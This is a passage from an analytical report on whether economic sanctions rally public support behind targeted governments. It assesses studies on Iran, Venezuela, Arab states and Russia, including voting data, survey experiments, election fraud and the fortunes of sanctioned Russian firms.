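| Had a great deal of confidence in the government | 16.9% | 18.9% |
| Had a great deal of confidence in parliament | 12.5% | 19.9% |

Confidence in the armed forces more than tripled, while confidence in the government hardly changed. Farzanegan and Gholipour conclude that people rallied around the institutions that defend the country and not around its civilian politicians. They then checked whether differences between the two samples could explain the changes, using an equation of this form:

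Y_i = α + β S_i + γ X_i + ε_i

Y_i is 1 if person i gave the answer in question and 0 otherwise, S_i is meant to represent sanctions, X_i stands for characteristics such as age, income and religiosity, and ε_i is the remaining variation. After adjusting for X_i, β was about 18 percentage points for pride, 21 for defence and 47 for confidence in the armed forces.

The weakness is in S_i, which is 1 for everyone interviewed in 2020 and 0 for everyone interviewed in 2005. β would be the same if we called the variable "after the rise of Islamic State" or "after smartphones". The survey included 4,166 people but covered only two years, so interviewing more people in those years could not separate the effect of sanctions from that of other events between them.

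One such event was the American killing of General Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, two or three months before the interviews. Ghafouri notes that vast crowds mourned him, although Iran had seen intense economic protests shortly before. Farzanegan and Gholipour suggest that his death helped bring out the effect of economic pressure, but it could have raised confidence in the armed forces even without sanctions. They also state that the interviews took place before Covid-19 had spread significantly in Iran, but this is doubtful because the country had one of the world's worst outbreaks by March.

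Comparisons with other countries strengthen the finding on national pride but weaken the one on defence. The share of people who were very proud of their nationality fell slightly across the whole survey, from 58.5 to 56.7 per cent, so Iran's increase was unusual. But the average share giving priority to defence rose from 11 to 21.8 per cent. Nearly half of Iran's increase on defence might therefore reflect a wider trend, although the set of countries changed between the two rounds.

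Fear might also explain some of the answers. People who had watched the state crush protests in late 2019 could have thought it wiser to praise the army. Yet most respondents did not express full confidence in the government and parliament, so they weren't too frightened to express any doubt. Criticising civilian politicians may have been safer than criticising the armed forces. Farzanegan and Gholipour describe their results as associations, not definite causal effects.

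Anger at the sender can grow alongside anger at the government. In *Has US misread the Iranian street?*, a 2018 article in The Christian Science Monitor, an analyst in Tehran said that dissatisfaction with the establishment was growing, but that Trump's actions made a popular uprising even less likely. NIAC's *How (not) to Win the Hearts and Minds of Iranians* reports the same mixture from informal interviews in several cities. One person opposed the regime but refused to let foreigners bully the country. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, campaigns against sanctions and did not use a representative sample, so the interviews show only that some people held both views.

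By 2026 any solidarity had weakened. Activist groups believed that the authorities had killed thousands of people during the demonstrations that began around New Year, according to the Guyana Inquirer's *US sanctions Khamenei aide, other Iranian officials over protest crackdown*. Some Iranians inside the country were calling for foreign military intervention, which Parsi, in *Iran’s Despair Is U.S. Policy*, attributes to a combination of repression and Western sanctions. Parsi has long criticized those sanctions, but whatever the cause, the people making these calls were not rallying behind their government. In August Fortune (2026) described a widening split between moderate officials and hardliners as the economy crashed. By then Iran also faced war and a naval blockade, so nobody can tell how much of this change the sanctions caused.

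### More votes without more supporters in Venezuela

A government's vote share can rise, as if people had rallied behind it, even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose a Venezuelan voting district has 400 government supporters and 600 opponents, and everyone votes. The government gets 40 per cent. If economic hardship drives 250 of the opponents abroad, the same 400 votes give it 53 per cent.

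*Why Economic Sanctions Backfire*, a study of Venezuela, argues that American sanctions helped the government of Nicolás Maduro, which they were meant to weaken. It uses records of formal employment and election results from before and after the sanctions. People and areas aligned with the opposition lost more jobs, probably because more of their workers emigrated. Districts that had been loyal to the opposition had sharper falls in turnout and disproportionate increases in support for the government. If this account is right, the sanctions backfired through emigration, without any rally in opinion.

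*Identifying Economic and Migration Effects of US Sanctions*, a working paper by Morales-Arilla, Santos and Partipilo Cornielles (2026), casts doubt on this. It compares municipalities that produce oil with those that do not, and finds similar turnout and migration in both. If sanctions on the oil industry had driven voters away, we might expect oil towns to have lost more of them. But lower oil revenue also reduced public spending in the rest of the country, and a comparison between regions would miss any emigration that this caused everywhere. Both sets of figures could be accurate, since one study divides the country by politics and the other by oil.

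Direct evidence about Maduro's popularity gives little support to the idea of a rally. He campaigned against the sanctions, but The Intercept (2024) reported that years of hardship had reduced support for his government, and that opposition leaders knew the sanctions were helping them win votes. In a poll that the Miami Herald covered in March 2025, two in three Venezuelans thought Maduro held the presidency illegitimately. The pollster said that many people saw international sanctions and foreign intervention as their best hope of change, because protesting at home had become too dangerous. The poll shows that people can live under severe sanctions without turning against the countries imposing them, but not that sanctions made Maduro unpopular, since repression and the disputed 2024 election account for much of the result.

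A sender might also influence the response by how it presents its sanctions. *Winning Hearts and Minds with Economic Sanctions?* (2020) reports a survey experiment in Venezuela that examined this, because earlier research had often found rallies but not how senders could prevent them. In Hungary and Poland, experiments on possible European Union sanctions found that the design of the measures affected public support about as much as whether the EU presented them as protecting the rule of law and had the domestic opposition's backing. Many people under sanctions cannot hear their opposition as freely as Hungarians and Poles could.

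### Sanctions in the name of democracy

Anger at a power that imposes sanctions may spread to the values it claims to defend. Between 2010 and 2019, people in Arab states under sanctions meant to promote democracy or human rights were less likely to think democracy suited their country. Researchers found this by combining the Global Sanctions Data Base with four rounds of the Arab Barometer, a regional opinion survey. They put respondents' ratings of democracy's suitability on a scale from 1 to 10 and estimated that these sanctions lowered the rating by 2.2 to 3.6 points, after adjusting for national conditions such as unemployment and personal characteristics such as age and education.

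They were aware that the causation could run the other way, since a country that is losing interest in democracy may attract sanctions. They therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects a country's chance of facing sanctions but should have no other connection with its people's views on democracy. They chose how closely each country voted with the United States at the United Nations. Governments that voted against Washington were more likely to face sanctions. But such governments may also fill schools and television with hostility to Western ideas, which would connect voting patterns to opinion in another way.

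The estimate is also surprisingly large. Before any adjustment, average support for democracy was only slightly lower in the countries under sanctions, so most of the gap of two to three and a half points comes from the statistical model. The researchers excluded Sudan, which had split in two in 2011, leaving only Egypt, Lebanon, Libya and Yemen as countries under democracy sanctions. Libya and Yemen had both fallen into civil war, and people there who doubted that democracy suited their country may have been thinking of what followed the uprisings rather than of foreign pressure.

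The effect was stronger where education and the media carried more patriotic content, although this difference was statistically significant in only two of the three models. Governments don't seem to have added patriotic content in response to the sanctions, since it stayed stable in Egypt and Lebanon and declined in Libya and Yemen. If the finding is right, the effect depends on how thoroughly a state has taught patriotism before the sanctions begin. Sanctions with other aims were associated with higher support for democracy in most of the models, which suggests that people were reacting to the stated purpose as well as to the economic pain.

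An experiment in India gives some support to this explanation. Liou (2024), in *Three Essays on the Initiation and Consequences of Economic Sanctions*, showed respondents competing accounts of human rights sanctions, one from the sender and one from their own government. People who saw both became less supportive of human rights. Information about sanctions also reduced respondents' sympathy for anti-government protesters, and an important reason was that they saw the sender as a threat. Because respondents were randomly assigned what to read, the experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Arab study, but it measured the effect of reading a message, not of living under sanctions.

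Democracy sanctions can also strengthen the opposition, as they did in Malawi. *Pressures From Home and Abroad* describes how foreign pressure in 1992 encouraged the movement against President Hastings Banda, who knew he would probably not survive the loss of external support. In October he announced a referendum, which led to a multiparty system, and he lost power in 1994. Malawi already had an organised opposition that shared the senders' goals. Banda could still repress it, but he could not easily replace his foreign backers.

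### Filling the square

Turnout is the easiest of the four outcomes for a government to arrange. On 31 January 2019, workers from Venezuela's state oil company joined an "anti-imperialist" march outside the presidential palace. The government had promoted the event, according to a caption in Common Dreams. The United States had imposed sanctions on the company three days earlier, but the opposition leader Juan Guaidó had declared himself interim president the previous week. The march could have been a response to either, and state employees have obvious reasons to attend whatever their views.

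Hellmeier and Weidmann (2020), in *Pulling the Strings?*, used the first global dataset on pro-government rallies in authoritarian states to argue that autocrats mobilise supporters selectively, in response to political threats. A big rally discourages rivals within the elite by making the government look strong, and it makes opposition protests harder to organise. But rallies are expensive, and they are risky because the organisers don't know exactly how much support they have and the crowd may clash with opponents.

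On this account, sanctions could lead to larger rallies without changing public opinion. If hardship makes protest or a split in the elite more likely, the government has more reason to bring its supporters onto the streets. A researcher who counted marchers might then wrongly conclude that the government was popular.

Onlookers don't always see such crowds as evidence of support. In survey experiments in Belarus and Russia, learning that participants had been pressured to attend or rewarded for it could make people think the government was less popular than they had previously believed. This effect was largest when employers had forced their staff to attend.

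### What surveys miss

A survey experiment can usually test only the effect of reading about sanctions or being reminded of them. Suppose five years of sanctions have raised a government's approval by 10 points. Everyone in the country already knows about the sanctions, so approval has risen both among people who read a reminder and among those who don't. The reminder might add only 1 point, and the experiment would hide a 10-point fall in the same way. Frye (2017), in *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally Around the Flag?*, found that reminders of sanctions did not raise Russians' support for their leaders, but the sanctions themselves could still have changed that support.

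People in autocracies may also hide their views or refuse to answer. In October 2024 a telephone survey of Iranians by CISSM (2025), a research centre at the University of Maryland, had a response rate of 51 per cent, which is high for a telephone poll. But if 70 per cent of respondents to such a poll said they trusted the army, the true share could be anywhere from 36 per cent (if none of the people missed trust it) to 85 per cent (if all of them do). Neither extreme is likely, but we can't work out from the sample size where the true share lies between them.

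Researchers can use a list experiment to check whether people are hiding their real views. They show half the sample three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president." If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 60 per cent of people support the president, and nobody has had to say whether they do. If 80 per cent say they support him when asked directly, roughly 20 points of that may be pretence. The method needs large samples because each answer gives little information.

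If a constant share of the population, say a tenth, exaggerates its loyalty, the change between two surveys could still be accurate. The comparison is most likely to mislead when a government responds to sanctions with more repression, because fear then increases along with economic pressure. Emigration causes a similar problem, since surveys inside the country no longer include the people who left.

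In comparisons of opinion before and after sanctions, it is also hard to separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the crisis that usually prompts them. An annexation, a disputed election or a nuclear programme can change opinion by itself, and may bring military threats as well. Comparing people with different exposure to sanctions, as Seitz and Zazzaro did, avoids some of this problem, but it requires differences in exposure that are unrelated to politics, which are hard to find.

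### Where the studies agree

The most consistent finding across the studies is that sanctions increase hostility toward the country imposing them. Hostility rose in Israel after a measure that cost almost nothing, people in India who read about sanctions saw the sender as a threat, and even Iranians who disliked their government resented American pressure. The main exceptions are people so opposed to their rulers that they welcome outside help, as some Venezuelans and Iranians have.

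The studies agree least about approval of the leader or government. Approval rose among Iranian influencers after comprehensive sanctions, barely changed for Iran's civilian government in the World Values Survey, and fell in Venezuela.

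## Did sanctions rally Russians behind Putin?

People who think sanctions strengthen the governments they target often cite Russia after 2014. *To Russia with Love?* (Gold, Hinz and Valsecchi, 2024) reports that Vladimir Putin's approval rose from 65 per cent in February 2014 to 80 per cent in April, based on surveys by the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation with a reputation for independence. Anthony Scaramucci, then an adviser to Donald Trump, thought sanctions had probably united the country behind Putin, and said Russians "would eat snow if they had to survive".

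### Fifteen points in two months

The broad sanctions on Russia can't have caused the rise in Putin's approval, which had already reached 80 per cent by April 2014, months before they were imposed. Russian troops occupied Crimea at the end of February. The United States announced its first sanctions on 6 March, and Russia annexed the peninsula on 18 March. The early sanctions were narrow asset freezes and travel bans. The broad ones came after a missile brought down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine on 17 July, killing 298 people. A group of 37 countries then limited Russian banks' access to foreign finance and stopped sales of arms and some oil equipment.

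The early sanctions could in principle have rallied Russians behind Putin. They came within two weeks of the annexation of Crimea, and a monthly poll can't separate the effects of two events so close together. It seems unlikely that Russians cared more about a few officials' foreign bank accounts than about Crimea, but the approval figures don't rule it out.

The broad July sanctions could still have helped Putin later. His approval stayed high for more than four years, even though the economy did badly and Russians have usually judged their leaders by the economy. The sanctions may have given him someone to blame, or people may have remained grateful for Crimea. The polls can't settle whether the sanctions raised or lowered his approval, because they don't measure what it would have been without them. His approval eventually fell while the sanctions were still in force, so they were not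 enough to keep it high, but they could have helped for a while.

### What reminders did

Frye, a political scientist at Columbia University, tried to separate the two causes with survey experiments. In November 2016 he asked 2,000 Russians to rate their country's leadership from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Before answering, some heard that the United States had imposed sanctions on Russia since 2014, and others heard that the European Union had. He repeated the survey with 1,600 people in January 2017 and added a group who heard that the American sanctions were a response to the annexation of Crimea.

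| What respondents heard first | November 2016 | January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.52 | 3.59 |
| The United States has imposed sanctions | 3.40 | 3.71 |
| The European Union has imposed sanctions | 3.46 | Not reported |
| The United States imposed sanctions because of Crimea | Not asked | 3.95 |

Reminders of sanctions alone made no statistically significant difference in either survey. The reminder that mentioned Crimea raised the rating by 0.36 compared with people who had heard nothing. Frye calls this 36 percentage points, but on a scale from 1 to 5 it is 9 per cent of the range. Both American reminders in January mentioned sanctions, so the difference between them, 0.24, is the cleanest measure of Crimea's own effect.

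Averages hid some differences between groups. In his summary for the Kennan Institute, a research centre on Russia and its neighbours, Frye reports that people who were already sceptical of Putin, or who had struggled financially over the past year, rated the leadership lower after a reminder of sanctions. When another group was told about the economy's poor performance since 2014, support fell sharply among Putin's supporters and sceptics alike. This suggests that the leadership had not persuaded most Russians to blame the West for the weak economy, since the reminder should otherwise have done it little harm.

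The sanctions did damage the reputation of the United States. In November its average rating was 2.10 among people who heard nothing and 1.92 among those reminded of its sanctions, and the drop was concentrated among Putin's supporters. The damage may not have been permanent. In January, people who heard that Trump was likely to weaken the sanctions rated the United States 0.31 higher than the baseline group did. But they were reacting to a prediction about a new president, and their reaction may have been partly to him.

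Frye concludes that Russians rallied around the annexation, not in response to the sanctions. He suggests that the sanctions gave the Kremlin less to rally people with because they targeted particular firms and officials and did the public little harm. His survey can't test this, since none of the respondents lived under broader sanctions. For the rule D > V + pR, the results do imply that V, the value of keeping Crimea, was high before the sanctions could raise it, because the annexation was popular in its own right. A leader who gave Crimea back would have lost the support it had brought him.

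Alexseev and Hale (2020), in *Crimea come what may*, reached a similar result by combining an experiment with surveys from before and after the 2014 sanctions. They found no broad backfire. Sanctions reduced Putin's support, but only by a little compared with what he had gained from annexing Crimea. They also found a "backlash of the better-off". Better-off Russians had been more likely to oppose the government, but after sanctions on its wealthy associates they became more likely to support it. Richer Russians might therefore have moved towards Putin while poorer ones moved away, with little change in his average support.

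### Trade losses and votes

Gold and colleagues studied votes instead of survey answers, and they did find a gain for Putin. They needed to know how much each region had lost because of sanctions, which is harder than it sounds because the price of oil collapsed at the same time. Their measure of a region's exposure is

E_r = (T*_r − T_r) / T*_r

T_r is what region r exported in 2014 and 2015, and T*_r is what it would have exported without sanctions. Suppose a region exported 100 a year before 2014 and 70.8 afterwards, and cheaper oil alone would have reduced its exports to 72. Sanctions then caused only 1.2 of the 29.2 fall, and E_r is 1.2 / 72, or about 0.017. Simply comparing exports before and after 2014 would attribute the whole fall to sanctions.

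To estimate T*_r, they used a gravity model, which explains trade between two places by how much one sells, how much the other buys and how costly it is for them to trade. They estimated the cost of trade between 75 Russian regions and 124 countries in 2012 and 2013. They then kept those costs fixed and let everything else, including the world market, change as it did in 2014 and 2015. The estimated effect of sanctions is the difference between the exports the model predicts and actual exports. They preferred exports to imports because Russia's own food ban also cut imports. They cite an estimate that the ban raised the prices of the banned foods by between 8 and 15 per cent within six months.

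The method treats any new obstacle to Russia's trade in those years as a result of sanctions. For example, if a German manufacturer dropped a Russian supplier out of disgust at the annexation, the lost sale counts as exposure to sanctions.

They then compared voting in about 2,200 districts before and after the sanctions, using the presidential elections of 2012 and 2018 and the parliamentary elections of 2011 and 2016:

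ΔY_i = α + β E_r + γ ΔX_i + ε_i

ΔY_i is the change in a party's vote share in district i, E_r is the exposure of the district's region, X_i is a set of characteristics such as population, education and industry, and ε_i is the remaining variation. For Putin and his party, United Russia, β was 0.486. They therefore gained about half a percentage point more of the vote for each extra 1 per cent of its exports that a region lost.

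The Communists lost about a third of a percentage point for each extra 1 per cent. Gold and colleagues find this plausible because the Russian Communist Party campaigns more on lost national greatness than on Marxism, so its voters were likely to move to Putin when the West seemed to be attacking the country. The liberal opposition neither gained nor lost, and turnout did not change measurably.

As a check, they tested whether exposure in 2014 was linked to changes in voting between the two elections before the sanctions, and found no link. The estimate was 0.019, and even the top of its margin of error, about 0.31, is well below 0.486.

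This check can't show whether the more exposed regions were also more enthusiastic about Crimea, because all the elections in it took place before the annexation. Exposure was higher in regions closer to the sanctioning countries, and people there might have felt more strongly about Ukraine. Gold and colleagues give some evidence against this, since the effect was if anything stronger in regions with weak trade ties to Ukraine, but trade is only a rough guide to how strongly people felt.

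### What "13 per cent" means

The best-known figure from this research is the abstract's estimate that the sanctions increased the vote share of Putin and his party by 13 per cent in the average district. The Kiel Institute, where two of the researchers work, repeats it in its summary, *Sanctions against Russia*. The regime's average vote share rose by 6.3 percentage points, from 60.0 per cent before the sanctions to 66.3 per cent after them, so a reader could easily mistake the 13 per cent for a huge effect. The claim can be read in three ways.

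| Reading of "13 per cent" | Effect of the sanctions | Vote share without them |
|---|---|---|
| 13 percentage points | 13 points | 53.3% |
| A vote share 13 per cent higher than it would have been | 7.6 points | 58.7% |
| 13 per cent of the rise | 0.8 points | 65.5% |

Only the last reading matches the paper's calculations. Average exposure was 0.017, and 0.486 × 0.017 is 0.0083, or 0.8 percentage points, which is 13 per cent of the 6.3-point rise. The paper reaches this figure by way of a district whose exposure is one standard deviation (0.029) higher, where the gain is 1.4 points, or 22 per cent of the rise.

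If the estimate is right, sanctions moved about 8 votes in every 1,000 to Putin in an average district. That is the opposite of what the sanctioning countries wanted, but the effect is far too small to explain his popularity.

Even the 0.8-point estimate doesn't capture the full national effect. It comes from comparing regions, so it misses any reaction the whole country shared, as does the comparison of Ukrainian homes with and without central heating. The true national effect could be larger, smaller or negative.

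### Voting near sanctioned firms

Sanctions on named companies allow a more local comparison. *Did Sanctions Help Putin?* (Peeva 2019) located 361 sanctioned firms and checked which of 58,763 polling stations had one within 10 kilometres. Between the presidential elections of 2012 and 2018, Putin's share of the vote rose by 18.2 percentage points at stations near a sanctioned firm, from 55.5 to 73.7 per cent, and by 10.4 points at the others.

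Most of that difference came from where sanctioned firms are located, not from sanctions. The firms are mainly in large, prosperous cities, where Putin had done badly in 2012 and had more room to improve. After Peeva adjusted for population and economic conditions, and compared only stations in the same administrative subregion, the gain near a sanctioned firm was 1.54 points, with a margin of error of 0.75 points. She calculates that this amounts to about 287,000 votes.

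The effect was not statistically significant in Moscow and St Petersburg, which have 60 per cent of the firms. It was also absent near firms that had lost employees since 2013. It was positive, though only weakly significant, near firms that had gained employees. Peeva reads this as evidence that Russians don't rally blindly, and that voters gave Putin credit only where the local firm was doing well.

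Her weakest result is a check on earlier elections. Between 2008 and 2012, before any sanctions, the regime's candidate lost 1.58 points at stations near firms that were later sanctioned, compared with other stations. Peeva argues that this earlier decline makes the later rise harder to explain away. Another reading is that these places swung against Putin in 2012, when he did unusually badly in the cities, and then swung back. The 1.58-point loss is almost the same size as the later 1.54-point gain. The loss may also be an error, because she had no addresses for the 2008 stations and had to match them by number, and the loss disappeared when she compared whole subregions.

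The votes may not reflect opinion either. Turnout rose near sanctioned firms in the areas most favourable to Putin, and Russian newspapers had reported that state companies had been told to get their workers to the polls. Pressure from managers to vote would produce the same figures as a rally. In a later version of the paper, Peeva attributes the effect to a third possible cause, increasingly patriotic language on state television.

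### Can all these results be right?

Frye found no rally, Alexseev and Hale found a small loss, and the two voting studies found small gains. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because a survey the size of Frye's can't detect an effect as small as 0.8 percentage points. If 8 people in every 1,000 moved from a rating of 2 to a rating of 5, the average would rise by 0.024. In Frye's January survey, the reminder of American sanctions raised the average by 0.12, with a p-value of 0.24. That implies a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, which is too wide to detect a rise of 0.024. The survey does rule out a very large response to the reminder, so the studies agree that sanctions added little to the 2014 rise in Putin's support.

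The studies also differed in what they tested and measured. Frye tested only the effect of a reminder of sanctions, whereas a lost export contract may have changed people's lives over several years. Someone can also switch from the Communists to United Russia without changing the mark out of 5 they give the leadership.

The findings on hardship are harder to reconcile. Frye's respondents in economic difficulty withdrew support when reminded of sanctions, Alexseev and Hale found that support shifted towards the better-off, and Peeva found gains only near growing firms. All three suggest that Putin benefited among people who were doing well. Yet Gold and colleagues found that he gained most where sanctions had done the most damage to trade.

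State compensation might explain it. If a region loses exports worth 2 billion roubles and Moscow sends 3 billion in contracts and subsidies, the region counts as badly exposed but its residents are better off, and they may be grateful to the government. Votes would then rise with trade losses even if nobody felt more patriotic. A region's exports can also fall without much effect on its households. The Chicago Council's *Few Russians Are Anxious about Western Sanctions* reports a November survey with the Levada Center in which 18 per cent of Russians said sanctions had caused their household serious problems, 27 per cent reported lesser ones and 53 per cent none.

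No study has tested the compensation explanation directly against the patriotic one. Gold and colleagues found no difference between districts with and without a sanctioned firm, so aid to those firms alone can't account for their result, but money spread across a whole region could.

### Could fraud explain the votes?

Fraud is a serious worry because both voting studies use official results. Russian results show signs of fraud, such as too many polling stations reporting exactly 50 or 75 per cent. Both studies look at changes between elections, so constant fraud would not bias their estimates, but fraud that increased more in the places sanctions hit hardest could.

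Gold and colleagues tested for fraud by checking whether suspiciously neat percentages became more common in exposed regions, and found no significant change. They also compared official results with the European Social Survey, in which about 2,500 Russians per round told an independent company how they had voted. The two sources rose and fell together, but the comparison covers only four very large regions, and some respondents may have falsely claimed to have backed the winner.

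Ballot stuffing alone doesn't explain the result, because it would also have raised turnout. Suppose a station has 1,000 registered voters, of whom 600 vote and 360 choose the regime, or 60 per cent. If officials add 100 false ballots for the regime, its share rises to 66 per cent (460 out of 700), but turnout also rises from 60 to 70 per cent. By the same arithmetic, adding 0.8 points to the regime's share through stuffing would raise turnout by about 1.4 points. The estimated effect on turnout at average exposure was 0.06 points, and even the top of its margin of error is below 1 point.

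A cruder kind of fraud might explain the pattern that Gold and colleagues found. If officials count Communist ballots for United Russia, the regime gains, the Communists lose and turnout stays the same. Nothing suggests that officials did this more in regions that had lost exports. The neat-percentages test would detect some of this fraud, but not where officials took care to report figures such as 63.7 per cent.

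### From the 2022 invasion to the 2026 election

The evidence since the full-scale invasion is weaker. Gold and colleagues report that Putin's approval rose from 64 per cent in February 2022 to 72 per cent in April. Severe sanctions followed the invasion within days, so their effect is harder to separate from that of the war than it was in 2014, when months passed between the annexation and broad sanctions. People may have been rallying to an army at war, reacting to sanctions, or becoming more careful about what they told interviewers.

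Whether Russians sincerely support Putin has become harder to check. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, describes list experiments on his popularity, which let people respond without directly stating their view of him. When the researchers repeated their 2015 experiments in 2020 and 2021, before public criticism of the war in Ukraine became a crime, they were considerably less certain of his true support.

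Wartime polls are better at showing how people experience sanctions. *Western Sanctions Have Largely Spared Ordinary Russians*, by El Baz, Smeltz and colleagues, reports that by May 2023 most Russians had become less concerned about sanctions and said they were not directly affected. Fear could bias these answers in either direction, since respondents who want to seem loyal might deny that sanctions work or complain about what the West has done. If the answers are broadly true, sanctions are less likely either to rally Russians behind Putin or to turn them against him, because people who feel no loss have little reason to blame the West or the Kremlin.

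The first parliamentary election since the invasion took place on 18–20 September 2026. Officially, United Russia won 58 per cent of the party vote and 355 of the 450 seats, and turnout was 59.32 per cent, according to Meduza's *United Russia secures constitutional majority in State Duma with 355 seats* (2026). Putin had explicitly linked the vote to support for Russian soldiers, as UNN's *2026 Russian State Duma elections* (2026) reports. Taken at face value, the results suggest that Russians have united after four and a half years of heavy sanctions.

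The official election figures are poor evidence that Russians rallied behind Putin. In August the Supreme Court removed the party list of Yabloko, which wants to end the war, and the authorities kept most prominent anti-war candidates out. *A Kreml várakozásait is felülmúlta Putyin pártja* (2026), in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, compares the result with earlier figures. A week before the vote, two pollsters, one of them state-run, put United Russia at 37.4 and 33 per cent. Exit polls put it at 49.4 and 52.8 per cent, and the official count a few hours later was close to 58 per cent.

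The paper also repeats Meduza's comparison of two polling stations in the same Moscow school. At the one with observers, the United Russia candidate received 90 votes and the Communist 125. At the other, which a journalist said had refused entry to an observer, the figures were 675 and 24.

Independent analysts working with incomplete returns put United Russia's real share of the vote at 34–35 per cent, according to Meduza's *Russian state officials say ruling party United Russia won 58%* (2026). One estimate in UNN's *System's Agony* (2026) uses the physicist Sergey Shpilkin's method, which looks for extra votes for the ruling party at polling stations with unusually high turnout. The method can overstate fraud if the party's real supporters live in places where more people vote. Another analyst thought up to 55 per cent of the party's votes might be false. Removing that many would leave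 it with about 38 per cent of the remaining votes.

The estimates roughly agree with each other and with the polls from the week before. The match may be partly luck, because polls often include undecided people in the total, which lowers every party's share. The columnist Sergei Parkhomenko, quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's rigged election gives Putin a mandate for all-out war* (2026), thinks it is pointless to look for voters' opinions in numbers the Kremlin made up.

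Even an accurate count would not isolate the effect of sanctions, because Russians were also voting during a war, with no anti-war party on the ballot. Nobody could repeat the study by Gold and colleagues with any confidence using the 2026 results, which may be wrong by more than 20 points, and by different amounts in different places. Gold and colleagues were looking for a difference of 0.8 points between regions.

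## Who gains inside a sanctioned country, and does that harden its policy?

A government can hold out against sanctions without becoming more popular. It needs the loyalty of the people who could remove it, such as generals, senior officials and the owners of large companies, and sanctions may leave those people unharmed or even richer. In that case, D in the rule D > V + pR is small for them, however much the country as a whole has lost.

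### Profits from scarcity

In *The Theory of International Economic Sanctions* (1988), the economists William Kaempfer and Anton Lowenberg treated a government's policy as the outcome of competition between interest groups. Sanctions change how much money each group has and how effectively it can influence policy. If they enrich the groups that favour the disputed policy, the policy may harden even as the country gets poorer. By the same reasoning, sanctions that mainly hurt those groups should help their opponents and may soften the policy.

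Farmers will pay up to 150 for the farm pump described earlier, and dealers can still bring it in through a third country for 115. If anyone may import it, competition will keep the price near 115. But if the government licenses only one dealer, he can charge almost 150 and keep nearly 35 on each pump, or nearly 350,000 a year on 10,000 pumps. He also knows he will lose the licence if he gives money to the opposition.

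In *International Sanctions against Violent Actors* (2022), a review of research on sanctions and violence, the political scientist Peksen suggests that sanctions can strengthen a regime. Leaders redirect public money to their supporters, who rely on them more as other sources of income dry up. In North Korea, party officials, military figures and business leaders have received luxury goods, better salaries and selective subsidies while most people have become poorer.

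Russia's government has also taken more control over who gets what. FREE Policy Briefs (2025) describes a surge in presidential decrees, subsidies to nearly every sector and tighter price controls since 2022, and interprets them as a way for the Kremlin to consolidate its economic power. But a government fighting a large war would probably want many of these controls even without sanctions.

### What happened to sanctioned Russian firms

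Ahn and Ludema (2017), in *The Sword and the Shield*, identified 584 companies that Western governments sanctioned after 2014, either directly or through a sanctioned individual. Compared with other companies in the same country and line of business, they lost on average about a quarter of their revenue, half of their assets and a third of their employees.

The Russian state protected some sanctioned firms. About a month after the first sanctions, it gave Bank Rossiya, which the United States had sanctioned, the sole contract to service the country's $36 billion wholesale electricity market. To see whether such help was systematic, Ahn and Ludema combined three official lists of firms that Moscow considered important to security, the economy or the financial system. The lists contained 374 firms, 40 of them under sanctions. In a later presentation of the study, Ahn (2022) reported that being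 on a list offset the average loss of revenue and about half of the loss of assets and jobs. With so few sanctioned firms on the lists, a few large rescues could strongly influence this result.

Ahn and Ludema's model suggests why a state might do this. A state that badly needs a firm's output can threaten to nationalise the firm and so take all of its profits in negotiations, but it then has to bear the loss when sanctions raise the firm's costs. In the model, such a firm is protected from the loss but earns nothing extra, so it has no financial reason to want the sanctions kept or lifted.

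Protecting firms from sanctions moves the cost to the state, and eventually to taxpayers. Ahn estimates that sanctioned firms lost $95 billion, or 4.2 per cent of Russia's national output in 2013, and that protected firms would have lost another $77 billion without help, bringing the total to 7.5 per cent. He compares this protection to a bulletproof vest, citing the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a bullet fired at someone wearing one is not wasted if the vest was expensive.

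These figures are rough. Ahn, who worked for the US State Department, calls the first estimate a naive extrapolation. The 2017 draft put the effect at only about 1.4 per cent of national output, based on lost revenue. The $77 billion also measures what protection saved the firms, which may differ from what it cost the state. Giving Bank Rossiya the electricity contract may have cost the treasury very little if some other bank would have earned the same fees.

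Nigmatulina (2023), in *Sanctions and Misallocation. How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost*, found that sanctioned firms did better than their rivals. She used this equation:

ln Y_it = α_i + γ_jt + θ_st + β S_it + ε_it

Y_it is a measure such as the capital or revenue of firm i in year t, and S_it is 1 once the firm is under sanctions. α_i and ε_it are defined as in Juhász's equation for French cotton, with firms in place of departments. γ_jt controls for anything that affects a whole industry in a given year, such as a fall in the oil price, and θ_st allows larger and smaller firms to follow different trends. If β is positive, sanctioned firms gained relative to others in the same industry.

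| | Ahn and Ludema | Nigmatulina |
|---|---|---|
| Firms compared | About 81,000 in 77 countries, three-quarters of them in Russia | About 600,000 in Russia |
| Period | 2012–2016 | 2012–2020 |
| Revenue of sanctioned firms, relative to others | Down by about a quarter | Up by about a fifth |
| Assets, relative to others | Down by about half | Up by more than a third |

Nigmatulina gives two reasons why her results differ from Ahn and Ludema's. Their sample included foreign companies owned by sanctioned Russians, some of which had to close after Western governments froze their assets. Their data also end in 2016, before most of the state's help had taken effect. Both reasons are plausible, and they imply that sanctions can damage an oligarch's holdings abroad while his firms at home grow.

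She also has evidence that the state was responsible for the growth. Sanctioned firms became about 5 percentage points more likely to supply the government, and those that already had contracts sold it about 40 per cent more. Their short-term borrowing rose by about 10 per cent, mostly from a banking system that the state dominates. The gains were largest among defence suppliers and firms on official "strategic" lists. But Russia was rearming in these years, so some defence firms would have received more orders even without sanctions.

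All of these results compare one group of firms with another, so firms that "gained" may still have shrunk. If sanctioned firms shrink by 5 per cent while their rivals shrink by 20, their size relative to those rivals rises by 19 per cent. Keerati describes a similar case in *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions*. American sanctions stopped the targeted companies from borrowing abroad, but the side effects hurt other Russian firms more.

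This was bad for the Russian economy because the sanctioned firms already had more capital than they could use well. If a rouble of machinery earns 50 kopecks a year at a sanctioned firm and a full rouble at its rival, moving 100 roubles of machinery to the sanctioned firm costs the country 50 roubles of output a year. Nigmatulina estimates that the shift of capital reduced Russia's overall productivity by 0.33 per cent, and by as much as 3 per cent in some industries. Sanctions alone might have moved capital towards more productive firms, but the state's rescue moved it to the sanctioned ones, particularly those owned by the state. These gained about 60 per cent more capital than unsanctioned firms, according to the 2022 version of Nigmatulina's paper.

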